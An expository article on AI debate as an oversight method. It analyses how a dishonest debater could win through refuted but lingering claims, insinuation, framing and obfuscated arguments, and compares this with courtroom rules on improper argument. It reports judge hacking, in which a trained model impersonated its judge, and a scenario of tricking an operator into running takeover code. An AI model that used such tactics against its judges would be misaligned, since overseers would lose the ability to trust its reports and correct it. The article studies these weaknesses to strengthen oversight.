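# Refuted claims that still sway the judge: a weakness of AI debate as an oversight method

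## How AI debate is supposed to reward the truth

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems more capable than their supervisors. It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving an AI system correct feedback on work that is too hard for the people giving the feedback.

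In ordinary training on human feedback, a model produces answers, people rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. This works while the raters can tell good work from bad, but sometimes they cannot. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell, just from reading it, whether or how it will run. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), even experts find it very difficult to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly.

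Reviewers can at least test code by running it, but plenty of other work offers no such test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. One example is deciding what a set of imperfect experiments implies about a model's safety. Training on reviewers' ratings is harmful for such tasks because it removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

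Irving and his co-authors sort tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when these are done well. In a third group, answers can have flaws too subtle for the supervisor to spot. Developers could train a system to point out these flaws, but it may allege flaws that aren't real, and then somebody has to point that out too. Debate continues this exchange until what remains is simple enough for the judge to decide.

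### The game and its reward

In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names one winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither has a reason to let the other's mistake pass. In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Experimenters often assign the sides instead, so that an honest debater defends the correct answer and a dishonest debater defends an incorrect one.

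Irving and colleagues illustrate how a debate proceeds with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

Suppose two weeks is soon enough, so the passport objection is false, and Alice knew this when she made it. As an invented example, say the judge has a 30% chance of picking Alice before the objection and an 80% chance after it. Without a reply, the false objection would raise her chance by 50 percentage points. Bob's reply brings it back to 30%, or lower if the judge holds the objection against her, and she has lost a turn she could have used to say something true about Alaska. A debater that expects the reply has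 no reason to make the objection. The judge doesn't have to catch the lie alone, because the opponent has a strong incentive to point it out.

### Why lying should be the harder job

All of this depends on one assumption, which Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where it holds, they hope the debaters will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone, and that both will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

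The best intuition Irving and colleagues offer for the assumption comes from a game about a photograph of a cat or a dog. The debaters can see the photograph but the judge cannot, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. The honest debater says that the picture shows a cat, and that the centre of a certain small rectangle is its green eye. The dishonest debater cannot admit that this is an eye, so they claim that the picture shows a dog playing in grass, with a blade of grass at that spot. The honest debater replies that there would then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and explaining away a mismatch takes another lie. Eventually the two disagree about one pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. Irving and colleagues played this game informally with people and found it extremely difficult to lie successfully once the players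 knew the game. This result is encouraging, but informal play among people who know the game is thin evidence.

They also ran an experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit announced in advance, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. So honesty had an advantage, even against an opponent that picked pixels to mislead. But the rules prevented debaters from lying about a pixel. Apart from the dishonest debater's opening answer, everything that reached the judge was true, so the experiment could not show how a false statement affects the judge after someone refutes it.

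When a claim is too large for the judge to check directly, the debaters can use recursive debate. They split the claim into smaller claims and keep splitting a disputed part until the judge can decide it. For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500, which commits her to a count for each half of the range. At least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

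Debate's theoretical appeal comes from a proof by Irving and colleagues that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that includes finding the best move in many board games. A judge who checks a single system's answer can settle only questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once someone supplies them. The judge in the proof is an algorithm, though, and Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy for what human judges might do. Debaters with limited computing power also face obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can find in a reasonable time.

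### One answer, or a whole training run

Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer unopposed. In some versions the judge can question the consultant. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback. They asked people to judge questions about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. With weaker AI models as judges, debate helped in some cases and hurt in others.

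*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at AI judges, using programming and logic problems. A critic reviewed a stronger model's solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judges stopped endorsing wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as testimony instead of checking them.

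These experiments use debate to settle one answer at a time, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed it as a training method. The judge's verdict supplies the reward, and over many rounds the model learns to do whatever wins. Once training is over, the debates can stop, and the model simply answers users' questions. The hope is that a model rewarded for surviving scrutiny has learned to give answers that would survive it.

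The judge's mistakes matter much more in this second use. In a single debate, a judge who errs one time in twenty creates a 5% risk of a wrong answer. In training, however, the debaters adapt to the judge. Random errors favour each side about equally and should cancel out over many rounds. But if the judge reliably falls for a confident tone, debaters who use it get slightly more reward, so training produces more of it, and a weakness that affected one debate in twenty may soon affect most of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, raises a similar worry about the questions that reach the judge. People may be right about nearly everything they normally get asked, but debaters trained to win could still steer the argument towards the rare questions that people get wrong.

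Researchers call it judge hacking when a model wins a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and the judge's approval as the reward. With no opponent, approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Among other things, the model learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary.

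Adding a critic that earned reward by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong kept both the judge's verdicts and the model's answers accurate for much longer. But the critic was learning from the same judge, which favoured length. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited each critique to 150 words.

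### What the judge has to do

Debate therefore needs judges who do not make systematic errors that debaters can exploit. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this an explicit condition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written at the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has been trained through debate to be honest. One of their key assumptions is "good human input", which means that human judgements, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that judges actually receive. They worry mainly about systematic error, such as errors caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions, and much less about random error. They expect good human input to be one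 of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and they do not think that current techniques can support a strong version of the whole argument.

Exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. This part of good human input is easy to overlook because the usual account of debate goes straight from the refutation to the liar's defeat. Irving and colleagues raised a related worry in 2018. In their game, one exposed flaw should be enough to lose, but they suspected that a judge who had just seen one of a debater's points exposed as misleading might still believe that debater's other, more emotionally convincing point. They thought the judge might need explicit instructions.

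Recognising the flaw may not be enough either. Suppose the judge in the holiday debate hears about the expedited passport and agrees that Alice's objection was false, but still feels vaguely uneasy about Bali. The chance of picking Alice was 30% before the objection and 80% after it, and now falls only to 40%. Bob has refuted the claim completely, yet Alice is ten percentage points more likely to be picked than before she made it. The assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie covers only whether the honest debater can find and state the refutation, while the reward depends on the judge's final judgement. For debate to reward the truth, exposing a false claim must also cancel its effect on the judge.

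## What an unretractable claim is and how it could win a debate

An unretractable claim keeps some of its effect on the judge even after the opponent refutes it or the speaker withdraws it. Lawyers say "you can't unring a bell" about such remarks. Alice's passport objection was unretractable because it still helped her after the judge accepted Bob's refutation.

Claims can linger like this by accident. The worry about AI debate concerns a debater that makes them on purpose, and three conditions mark out that tactic:

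- The debater expects the opponent to refute the claim.
- The judge accepts the refutation.
- The claim still moves the verdict towards the debater who made it.

If any of the three conditions is missing, the problem is more familiar. A debater who doesn't expect a refutation is gambling that the opponent will miss the lie, and the remedy is a better opponent. If the judge rejects the refutation, the honest debater has failed to persuade. If the claim no longer affects the verdict, the dishonest debater has wasted a turn.

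We can tell whether a claim moved the verdict by comparing the debate with one in which nobody made or refuted the claim. Looking only at the refutation's effect would be misleading. Bob's reply cut Alice's chance from 80% to 40%, but she had started at 30%. Her objection had gained her 50 percentage points and she kept 10 of them, so its residual influence was 20%.

An AI debater counts as "expecting" a refutation if it keeps making such claims in debates where they are reliably refuted. It doesn't need a plan or a sense of guilt.

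### Why a debater might gain from a lie that fails

The argument that this tactic could spoil AI debate has four premises:

1. Some claims leave residual influence on the judge after refutation.
2. That influence helps the debater who made the claim.
3. Exposure costs the debater less than the claim gains.
4. Training finds tactics that pay and reinforces them.

If all four hold, a debater can do best by lying even against an opponent who refutes every lie. Lying could still be harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and his co-authors assumed. But it would be false that, with enough skill, the "optimal debate strategy converges to making valid arguments for true conclusions". Eli Tyre treats this further assumption as critical in the 2022 post *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, and thinks that without it, debate adds no safety guarantee at all.

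Whether a refuted claim still influences the judge depends on the judge's psychology or, if the judge is a model, on how that model processes a transcript. Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetorical presentation can influence judgements even when the other side can respond. That is suggestive, but a response can fail to convince the judge, and the tactic is about claims that keep their influence after a convincing refutation. Experiments in which people hear a claim and are then told to disregard it are a closer test.

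Any influence that remains may hurt the liar, because a judge who resents the lie may end up less favourable to the liar than before. But the dishonest debater is usually behind, so even confusing the judge is useful. If the claim and its refutation leave the judge unsure which side to favour, the judge's belief moves towards even odds, which helps the losing side. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists creating confusion to force a draw among the dishonest strategies that concerned them. Their team at OpenAI had spent the second half of 2019 running debates between people, mostly on tricky physics puzzles. In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater often gained control of the "narrative flow" and steered it away from the weak parts of the argument. The debates did not work reliably even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

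A debater caught lying can lose a turn, some credibility or the whole debate. The lost turn may not matter much, because the honest debater also has to use a turn to refute the lie. Barnes and colleagues had the impression that debates went worse when the honest debater was reduced to attacking the dishonest case than when the honest debater made a constructive argument. A lie that takes up a turn from each side may therefore benefit the liar even if it is exposed.

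Whether a refuted lie loses the debate depends on how the judge decides. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that they lied. They consider this much easier than weighing the overall strength of each side's case. If judges follow the instruction, a lie that the opponent is sure to expose is the worst move a debater can make. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) likewise derives its prediction that optimal debaters never lie from both the hypothesis that lies are easier to refute than the truth and a restriction on how the judge decides.

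So the argument for debate already included an answer to this tactic, but judges have to apply it. A judge may be unsure whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake, and the debater who made it will probably say that the point never mattered much. A judge who starts weighing the two cases as a whole has stopped following the instruction, perhaps without noticing.

Training could produce this tactic even if nobody designs it and the model doesn't understand why it works. If debates that contain a refuted lie go slightly better for the liar on average, training makes such lies more frequent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting a judge's blind spots is considerably easier to learn than convincing the judge of a true solution when the opponent has offered a flawed one. However, a judge has many blind spots, and if length or a confident tone wins debates more easily, models may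 learn to rely on those and never learn this tactic. Evidence that models learn to exploit judges is therefore only indirect evidence that they would learn to do it this way.

### How much influence has to remain

The people who design a debate have more direct control over the penalty for being caught in a false claim than over the judge's psychology. A simple mathematical model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how large that penalty has to be.

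A judge starts at even odds between two answers. The honest debater's evidence favours the right answer 2 to 1, so the judge gives that answer a probability of 67%. The dishonest debater then makes a false claim that favours the wrong answer 6 to 1. Odds multiply, so the odds on the right answer fall to 2 to 6, a probability of 25%. Then the honest debater refutes the claim, and the judge accepts the refutation.

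A perfect refutation would restore the judge's belief in the truth to 67%. An imperfect one can be described on the log-odds scale, which takes the logarithm of the odds so that separate pieces of evidence add up. Leaving half of a claim's weight on this scale means taking the square root of its odds, so a 6 to 1 claim still counts for about 2.4 to 1. In general, if a share r of the weight remains, the odds on the truth are 2/6ʳ. With 30% of the weight left, belief in the truth is 54%. With 50% left, it is 45%, so the judge leans towards the wrong answer. The judge is at even odds when about 39% of the weight remains, because 6ʳ then equals 2.

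The effect on the verdict depends on how the judge turns belief into a choice. Suppose first that the judge always picks the more likely answer. A lie that keeps less than 39% of its weight then doesn't change the verdict in this debate, but that depends on the honest evidence being this strong. If the honest evidence favoured the truth only 1.5 to 1, a lie that kept 30% of its weight would lower belief in the truth from 60% to 47% and flip the verdict. A heavier lie can flip the verdict while keeping a smaller share of its weight. Against the original 2 to 1 evidence, a claim that weighs 20 to 1 would bring the judge to even odds by keeping 23%, although a judge may also find an outrageous claim easier to put aside.

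Over a training run, some debates will be close and others lopsided, so even a little residual influence will tip a few of them. A simple way to represent this is a judge who chooses in proportion to belief, picking an answer 45% of the time when its probability is 45%. For such a judge, any influence that remains is worth having:

| Share of the lie's weight that remains | Judge's belief in the truth | Dishonest debater's chance of winning | Forfeiture rate at which the lie stops paying |
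|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 37% | 11% |
| 30% | 54% | 46% | 28% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 39% |
| 100% | 25% | 75% | 56% |

The last column concerns a forfeiture rule, under which a debater caught in a lie loses the whole debate. Suppose half the lie's weight remains, so that lying raises the dishonest debater's chance of winning from 33% to 55% when the judge does not enforce the rule. If the judge enforces it in a third of debates, the liar still wins about 37% of the time, more than the 33% expected from honesty. Lying stops helping only when the judge enforces the rule at least about 40% of the time, so the rule can remove the incentive to lie even if enforcement is far from perfect.

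A milder penalty is for the judge to treat the lie as evidence about who is right, because a debater with a good case has less need to lie. In the same example, exposing the lie would have to count about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the truth just to cancel the claim's remaining effect on the judge. A judge who only stops trusting the liar's other statements may not offset that effect.

The model also shows that debate training can fail even when the judge's verdicts are accurate. Suppose the honest debater also makes a false claim, of the same weight, for the correct answer. The remaining effects of the two lies cancel out, and the judge's belief in the correct answer returns to 67%. The judge is right as often as before, but each debater would now win less often if it alone stopped lying. Training by debate is meant to produce an honest model, so this would be a failure that the judge's accuracy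 does not reveal.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose that an honest debater misremembers a date, the opponent corrects it, and the judge accepts the correction but remains slightly influenced. The claim is unretractable, but making it was not the tactic, because the debater did not expect a refutation. That distinction seems right for a single debate, but it matters much less over a training run, because the reward depends on the verdict and not on intentions. If a certain kind of mistake helps win debates, it would be odd to keep calling it a mistake after enough training, because the model will have learned to make it more often.

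Insinuating questions are harder, because a question is neither true nor false. Alice might ask, "Why did the hotel in Bali stop publishing its safety inspections?" when it never stopped. She has asserted nothing, but the judge will infer that the hotel is hiding something. It makes sense to treat that implied statement as the claim. Bob can refute it by showing the latest inspection, and if the judge accepts this but still feels uneasy about the hotel, the question meets all three conditions. A rule that punishes only false assertions would not cover it.

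A true but irrelevant fact raises a similar difficulty. Bob can't refute the fact, so he has to attack the implied claim that it bears on the answer. If the judge agrees that the fact is irrelevant but still leans towards Alice because of it, Alice has used the tactic without saying anything false. A judge who doesn't see that the fact is irrelevant has been misled in the ordinary way.

The available examples are mostly of this ordinary kind. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, AI judges could pick a statement from a debate and have an oracle check whether it was true. Sometimes the check made the verdict worse. For a small judge (8 billion parameters), about 80% of these failures happened because it picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the oracle's confirmation to mean that the dishonest argument was better. For a 70-billion-parameter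 judge, the more common failure was that the oracle marked a true statement by the honest debater as false. The post attributes the small judge's typical failure to poor choice of questions and fallacious reasoning, and expresses the hope that both will diminish as models improve. Nothing suggests that these judges had first accepted that the fact was irrelevant.

Framing can have the same effect on a larger scale. In the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest arguments that broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that an exchange can verify the right proposition while giving the overseer a strategically chosen interpretation of the evidence. Even if a protocol produces a correct verdict and keeps each report accurate,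 it may not control what else the transcript conveys. Checking individual statements is therefore only a partial defence, however reliable the checks are.

Finally, a debater may make many weak claims at once. Ten false claims that each weigh 1.2 to 1 combine to about 6 to 1, the same as the single lie in the model. If the honest debater refutes all ten and each keeps half its weight, the judge ends up at 45% belief in the truth, as before. If the honest debater has room to refute only five, but does so perfectly, the other five keep their full weight and the judge again ends up at 45%. Only the first debate involves residual influence, since the remaining weight in the second comes from claims the honest debater had no space to answer.

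No one could tell the two apart from the verdicts alone, and in a real debate both are likely to happen together. Statements in the free-text physics debates were limited to 350 characters, which leaves little room to answer ten points. Barnes and colleagues also found that judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had addressed. An experiment on the tactic therefore needs to show that the honest debater answered each claim and that the judge accepted the answer.

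### Flaws nobody can find, and judges who can't reason

A dishonest debater can win in two other ways that look similar but need different remedies. One is the obfuscated argument, where the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which step fails.

Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She believed that without friction it must, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite the Bernoulli principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and argue that the pressures differ, so one jet must go further. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the error.

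An unretractable claim wins even though it has been refuted, unlike an obfuscated argument, which wins because nobody refutes it. A judge who completely discarded every refuted claim would be immune to unretractable claims, but obfuscated arguments could still fool them. Buhl and colleagues base their safety case on a new debate protocol that they believe avoids obfuscated arguments, provided that small changes in the probabilities fed into the computation do not much affect its result. Even if the protocol works, it does not help a judge who understands and accepts the refutation but still leans towards the wrong answer.

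Ambiguity can also keep a refutation from convincing the judge. In a puzzle about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, a dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice together with the air, whose displacement does not. The debater used whichever meaning suited the challenge. While the debater can keep switching meanings, the judge never accepts that the claim is false, so the claim is hard to refute but not yet unretractable. It could become unretractable once the honest debater establishes which meaning is intended.

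The other way to win is to attack the judge's ability to judge. The main worry in Michael Cohen's 2020 post *The "AI Debate" Debate* is that a debater could gain by tricking the human operator into running dangerous code. That code might seize control of the world, replace the operator with something else and award that debater the win. In a less dramatic version, a message affects an AI judge the way malicious input affects a faulty program, and the judge names a winner without considering the arguments. The comments impersonating the judge that appeared in Kenton and colleagues' training runs may have worked partly this way.

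Refuting such a message doesn't help, because the judge is no longer following the argument. The remedy has to come earlier, by limiting what debaters can send or what the judge can do. With an unretractable claim, the judge can still follow the exchange and correctly say which claim was false, but the claim still affects the verdict. A juror is in much the same position after hearing something improper that the trial judge has told them to disregard.

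## How courts prevent, correct and punish improper argument

American trial law forbids lawyers from presenting certain things to a jury, such as inadmissible evidence or a personal opinion that the defendant is guilty. Some lawyers do it anyway, occasionally on purpose. This improper advocacy is the closest courtroom equivalent to making a claim one expects to be refuted. The trial judge can try to keep the jury from hearing the remark, correct it afterwards, or stop the trial. An appeals court can later overturn the verdict, and the lawyer may be punished.

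One question in an Illinois murder trial in the early 1980s tested most of these remedies. The defendant, Charles Miller, testified that two other men had committed the murder and then come to him for advice. One of them, Randy Williams, had already testified under a plea deal that all three had shot the victim. Early in cross-examination, the prosecutor asked Miller, "Why didn't you tell this story to anybody when you got arrested?"

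The police had warned Miller that he had the right to remain silent. In *Doyle v. Ohio* (1976), the Supreme Court had held that prosecutors may not use a suspect's silence after that warning to discredit his testimony, because the warning implies that he won't be penalized for staying silent. By asking about Miller's silence, the prosecutor invited the jurors to infer that an innocent man would have spoken up at once, without stating anything false. The jurors could draw that inference before anyone had time to object. The Supreme Court ended the dispute in *Greer, Warden v. Miller* (1987) by letting the conviction stand.

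### Keeping the remark from the jury

Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. For instance, a photograph of a victim's injuries may prove little that anyone disputes but still make jurors angry enough to convict. Pace University's *Emotional Influence in the Courtroom* describes the rule as a final check on evidence that has already satisfied the other rules.

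The committee that drafted Rule 103 of the Federal Rules of Evidence thought that excluding evidence would probably be "a pointless procedure" if the jury learned about the evidence from the argument over whether to exclude it. Rule 103(d), which Florida Justice's *FRE 103 Rulings on Evidence* reprints, therefore requires judges, as far as practicable, to run the trial "so that inadmissible evidence is not suggested to the jury by any means". Lawyers can ask for a ruling before the trial starts, through a motion in limine. Once it has started, they can argue at the judge's bench, out of the jury's earshot, or the judge can send the jury out. *§ 6.10 Hearings Out of the Jury's Presence* describes the same three options in North Carolina.

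Illinois tried Miller under its own rules, but his lawyer could likewise have asked for an order forbidding the prosecutor to mention his silence. A lawyer who violates such an order can't claim it was a mistake. The order can't stop a lawyer who is determined to ask, because jurors at a live trial hear the question at the same moment as the judge.

### Correcting it

Miller's lawyer objected immediately and, out of the jury's hearing, requested a mistrial. The trial judge refused the mistrial but sustained the objection and gave a curative instruction, telling the jurors to "ignore [the] question, for the time being". In a second curative instruction, before deliberations began, the judge told them to disregard every question to which a lawyer had successfully objected. If Miller had answered, the judge could also have struck the answer. The jurors would still have heard it, but they would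 not have been allowed to treat it as evidence.

Under Rule 105, a trial judge can admit evidence for one purpose, or against one party, and give jurors a limiting instruction not to use it for any other purpose or against anyone else. In some trials, for example, jurors hear about a defendant's earlier convictions because these affect the sentence, and the trial judge tells them to ignore the convictions when they decide guilt.

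Asking for a correction can hurt the side that asks. Justice William Brennan argued in a U.S. Supreme Court dissent that a curative instruction itself draws attention to the defendant's silence. He quoted an earlier opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens, who had compared it to telling jurors "not to think of a white bear". The lawyer for the defendant, Miller, never asked for a more specific instruction. The majority held this against Miller, because it was his lawyer's job to decide which correction would serve him best. But the lawyer may reasonably have decided that the jury should hear as little as possible about the silence.

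The prosecutor did not mention Miller's silence again, but told the jury in closing argument that Williams had given his account "shortly after his arrest" and that they had to believe either Williams or Miller. Brennan thought the prosecution "got full mileage" from the forbidden question this way. The majority found that debatable and noted that the defence had not objected on this ground. If Brennan was right, the question still helped the prosecution because jurors could contrast Miller's silence with the remark about Williams. A debater could build on a refuted claim in the same way, so deleting the claim from a transcript might not be enough if later arguments still depend on it.

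### Starting again

A mistrial ends the trial without a verdict, and a new jury normally hears the case. If the trial judge refuses to declare a mistrial, a convicted defendant can appeal.

The jury convicted Miller, who got 80 years in prison. An Illinois appeals court overturned the conviction because the evidence was not strong enough to remove all reasonable doubt about the question's effect, but the Illinois Supreme Court restored it. Miller then went to federal court, where the trial court found "no possibility" that the question had contributed to the verdict. A federal appeals court disagreed twice, first as a panel and then as a full court, before the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the prosecution. Three of the dissenting appeals judges described the episode as a "fifteen-second colloquy". The courts disagreed for years about whether the question had affected the verdict, and they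 could not find out because nobody could hold the same trial again without it.

How much doubt an appeals court tolerates depends on the test it applies. After a constitutional error at trial, a conviction normally stands only if it is clear beyond reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to it. Other misconduct by a prosecutor falls under the test in *Donnelly v. DeChristoforo* (1974), which is much more favorable to the prosecution because the defendant has to show that the misconduct made the whole trial so unfair that the conviction denied him due process. The prosecutor in that case hinted in his closing speech that the defendant was really hoping for a conviction on a lesser charge. The trial judge told the jury to disregard the remark, and the conviction stood.

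In Miller's case, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the easier test. The majority reasoned that nobody had broken the rule in *Doyle*, because the trial judge had sustained the objection at once and never let the prosecution use Miller's silence. The correction therefore helped the prosecution on appeal, whether or not it had worked on the jurors.

### The presumption that jurors obey

This reasoning rests on a presumption that jurors follow instructions. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, courts normally presume that a jury will disregard inadmissible evidence when told to, unless there is an "overwhelming probability" that the jurors cannot comply and a strong likelihood that the evidence would be "devastating" to the defendant. A remark can therefore influence a verdict slightly and still fall far short of the exception. The Court also worded the presumption to cover evidence presented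 "inadvertently", but applied it to a question that a prosecutor had chosen to ask.

Some judges have been scathing about this presumption. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Krulewitch v. United States* (1949), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that all practising lawyers know it to be "unmitigated fiction" that instructions can overcome prejudicial effects. He was writing about conspiracy trials, in which jurors hear a jumble of things that other people said and did. Prosecutors had tried Krulewitch four times, resulting in two mistrials and two convictions, and the Court overturned the last conviction because one piece of hearsay might have swayed the jury. A New Jersey appeals court quoted Jackson's line in 2025, according to Syfert's *Krulewitch v. United States*, an automated index of citations.

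In *J. Monroe Dunn v. United States*, a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reviewed a tax case against the mayor of a small town in Georgia. The prosecutor had told the jury at the outset that this was "one of the most flagrant cases we have ever tried". In closing, he insinuated that a politician in the mayor's position must have taken kickbacks, and the trial judge told the jurors to "disabuse your minds of that statement". Judge Gewin (1962) wrote that this instruction could not remove the prejudice, since after someone throws a skunk into the jury box, "you can't instruct the jury not to smell ...". The court ordered a new trial, partly because of these remarks and partly because the trial judge had let the jury treat an accountant's list as an admission of guilt. Gewin also pointed out that it would have been fairly simple to dismiss the jury and choose another after the opening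 speech, when little of the trial would have had to be repeated.

The Supreme Court made an exception in 1968 to the presumption that jurors follow instructions. Prosecutors had tried George Bruton and William Evans together for robbing a post office. A postal inspector testified that Evans had confessed and had named Bruton as his partner. Evans did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not cross-examine him, and the trial judge told the jurors to use the confession only against Evans. In *Bruton v. United States*, Justice Brennan (1968) held that this instruction was not an adequate substitute for cross-examination. He wrote that in some situations the risk that jurors will not or cannot obey is too great, and the consequences for the defendant too serious, to presume that they will. He quoted the appeals judge Learned Hand, who had said such instructions recommend a "mental gymnastic"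 that is beyond anybody's powers. Hand had still tolerated them, because he thought that letting the jury hear the evidence probably helped the search for truth.

Later decisions kept the exception narrow. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a confession that omitted every reference to the other defendant, even though her own testimony later connected her to it. In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), it disallowed a confession because a detective had read out the word "deleted" in place of names, and jurors could easily tell that it meant the man sitting beside the confessor. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), a murder case, an agent testified that one defendant had confessed to driving a van while "the other person he was with" shot the victim. Prosecutors had already told the jury that Adam Samia was in the passenger seat and fired the gun. Justice Thomas held for a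 six-to-three majority that this confession was acceptable with a limiting instruction.

Justice Elena Kagan's dissent accused the majority of "elevating form over substance", because any juror could work out who the other person was. *You Should See “The Other Person”*, in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, agrees with the dissenters that the decision all but overrules *Bruton*. It is at least hard to see why jurors could follow the instruction when a name is replaced with "the other person" but not when it is replaced with "deleted".

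The U.S. Supreme Court keeps the presumption that jurors follow instructions largely for practical reasons. In *Richardson*, it called the rule "pragmatic", based less on certainty that the presumption is true than on a reasonable compromise between the interests of the state and the defendant. Without it, there would be more mistrials and appeals, and many defendants who could be tried together would need separate trials. Victims would have to testify again, and the defendants tried last would know the prosecution's case in advance. Thomas gave much the same reasons in 2023. Brennan acknowledged that some inadmissible evidence gets into almost every trial. If every slip required a new jury, few trials would finish.

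Verdicts also have to become final at some point. Stevens thought the question to Miller was serious enough to justify a new trial on direct appeal. He voted to uphold the conviction because Miller was challenging it later, in separate federal proceedings, where he thought undoing a verdict required a more fundamental error. So courts keep the presumption for reasons that have little to do with how jurors think, and its survival is poor evidence that instructions work. The judges' doubts are better evidence because they come from long experience, but appeals judges don't watch juries deliberate. Brennan conceded that nobody could determine whether Bruton's jury had ignored the confession.

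### When the lawyer does it on purpose

If an instruction to the jury is always a sufficient remedy, a lawyer has little to lose by making an improper remark. Justice Simon of the Illinois Supreme Court wrote of Miller's trial that a prosecutor "would have little incentive to avoid such inquiries" if they risked only an objection and a caution to the jury. He was dissenting, and the dissenters in the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted his opinion at length. The worry about AI debate follows the same reasoning.

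Courts are harsher when the misconduct is persistent. In *Berger v. United States* (1935), a counterfeiting case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the prosecutor bullied witnesses and attributed to them things they had not said. His questions suggested that Berger had threatened him in a corridor, but he never offered proof. When a witness had trouble identifying Berger, the prosecutor told the jury that she did know Berger, but that the rules of "the most complicated game in the world" prevented him from bringing this out. The trial judge sustained some objections and told the jury to disregard some remarks. The Supreme Court found this response too mild to undo the damage and ordered a new trial.

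The U.S. Supreme Court stressed that the case against Berger was weak and said that overwhelming evidence might have led to a different result. That fits the earlier model, in which a lingering lie matters most in close cases. But a new trial does little to deter misconduct. A prosecutor with a weak case is likely to lose if he follows the rules. If he breaks them, he may get a conviction that stands, and otherwise he usually gets another chance with a new jury. Either is better for him than an acquittal, which is final.

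A prosecutor who expects an acquittal might even want a mistrial, and could make a forbidden remark that forces the defence to ask for one. The Constitution's ban on double jeopardy, meaning a second prosecution for the same offence, does not normally prevent a retrial when the defendant requested the mistrial. The Supreme Court considered this problem in *Oregon v. Kennedy* (1982), a case about the theft of a rug. Quimbee's *Oregon v. Kennedy* recounts that the prosecutor asked a witness several questions about why he had filed a complaint against Kennedy, including whether Kennedy was a "crook". The trial judge granted a mistrial, and Kennedy argued that the state could not try him again.

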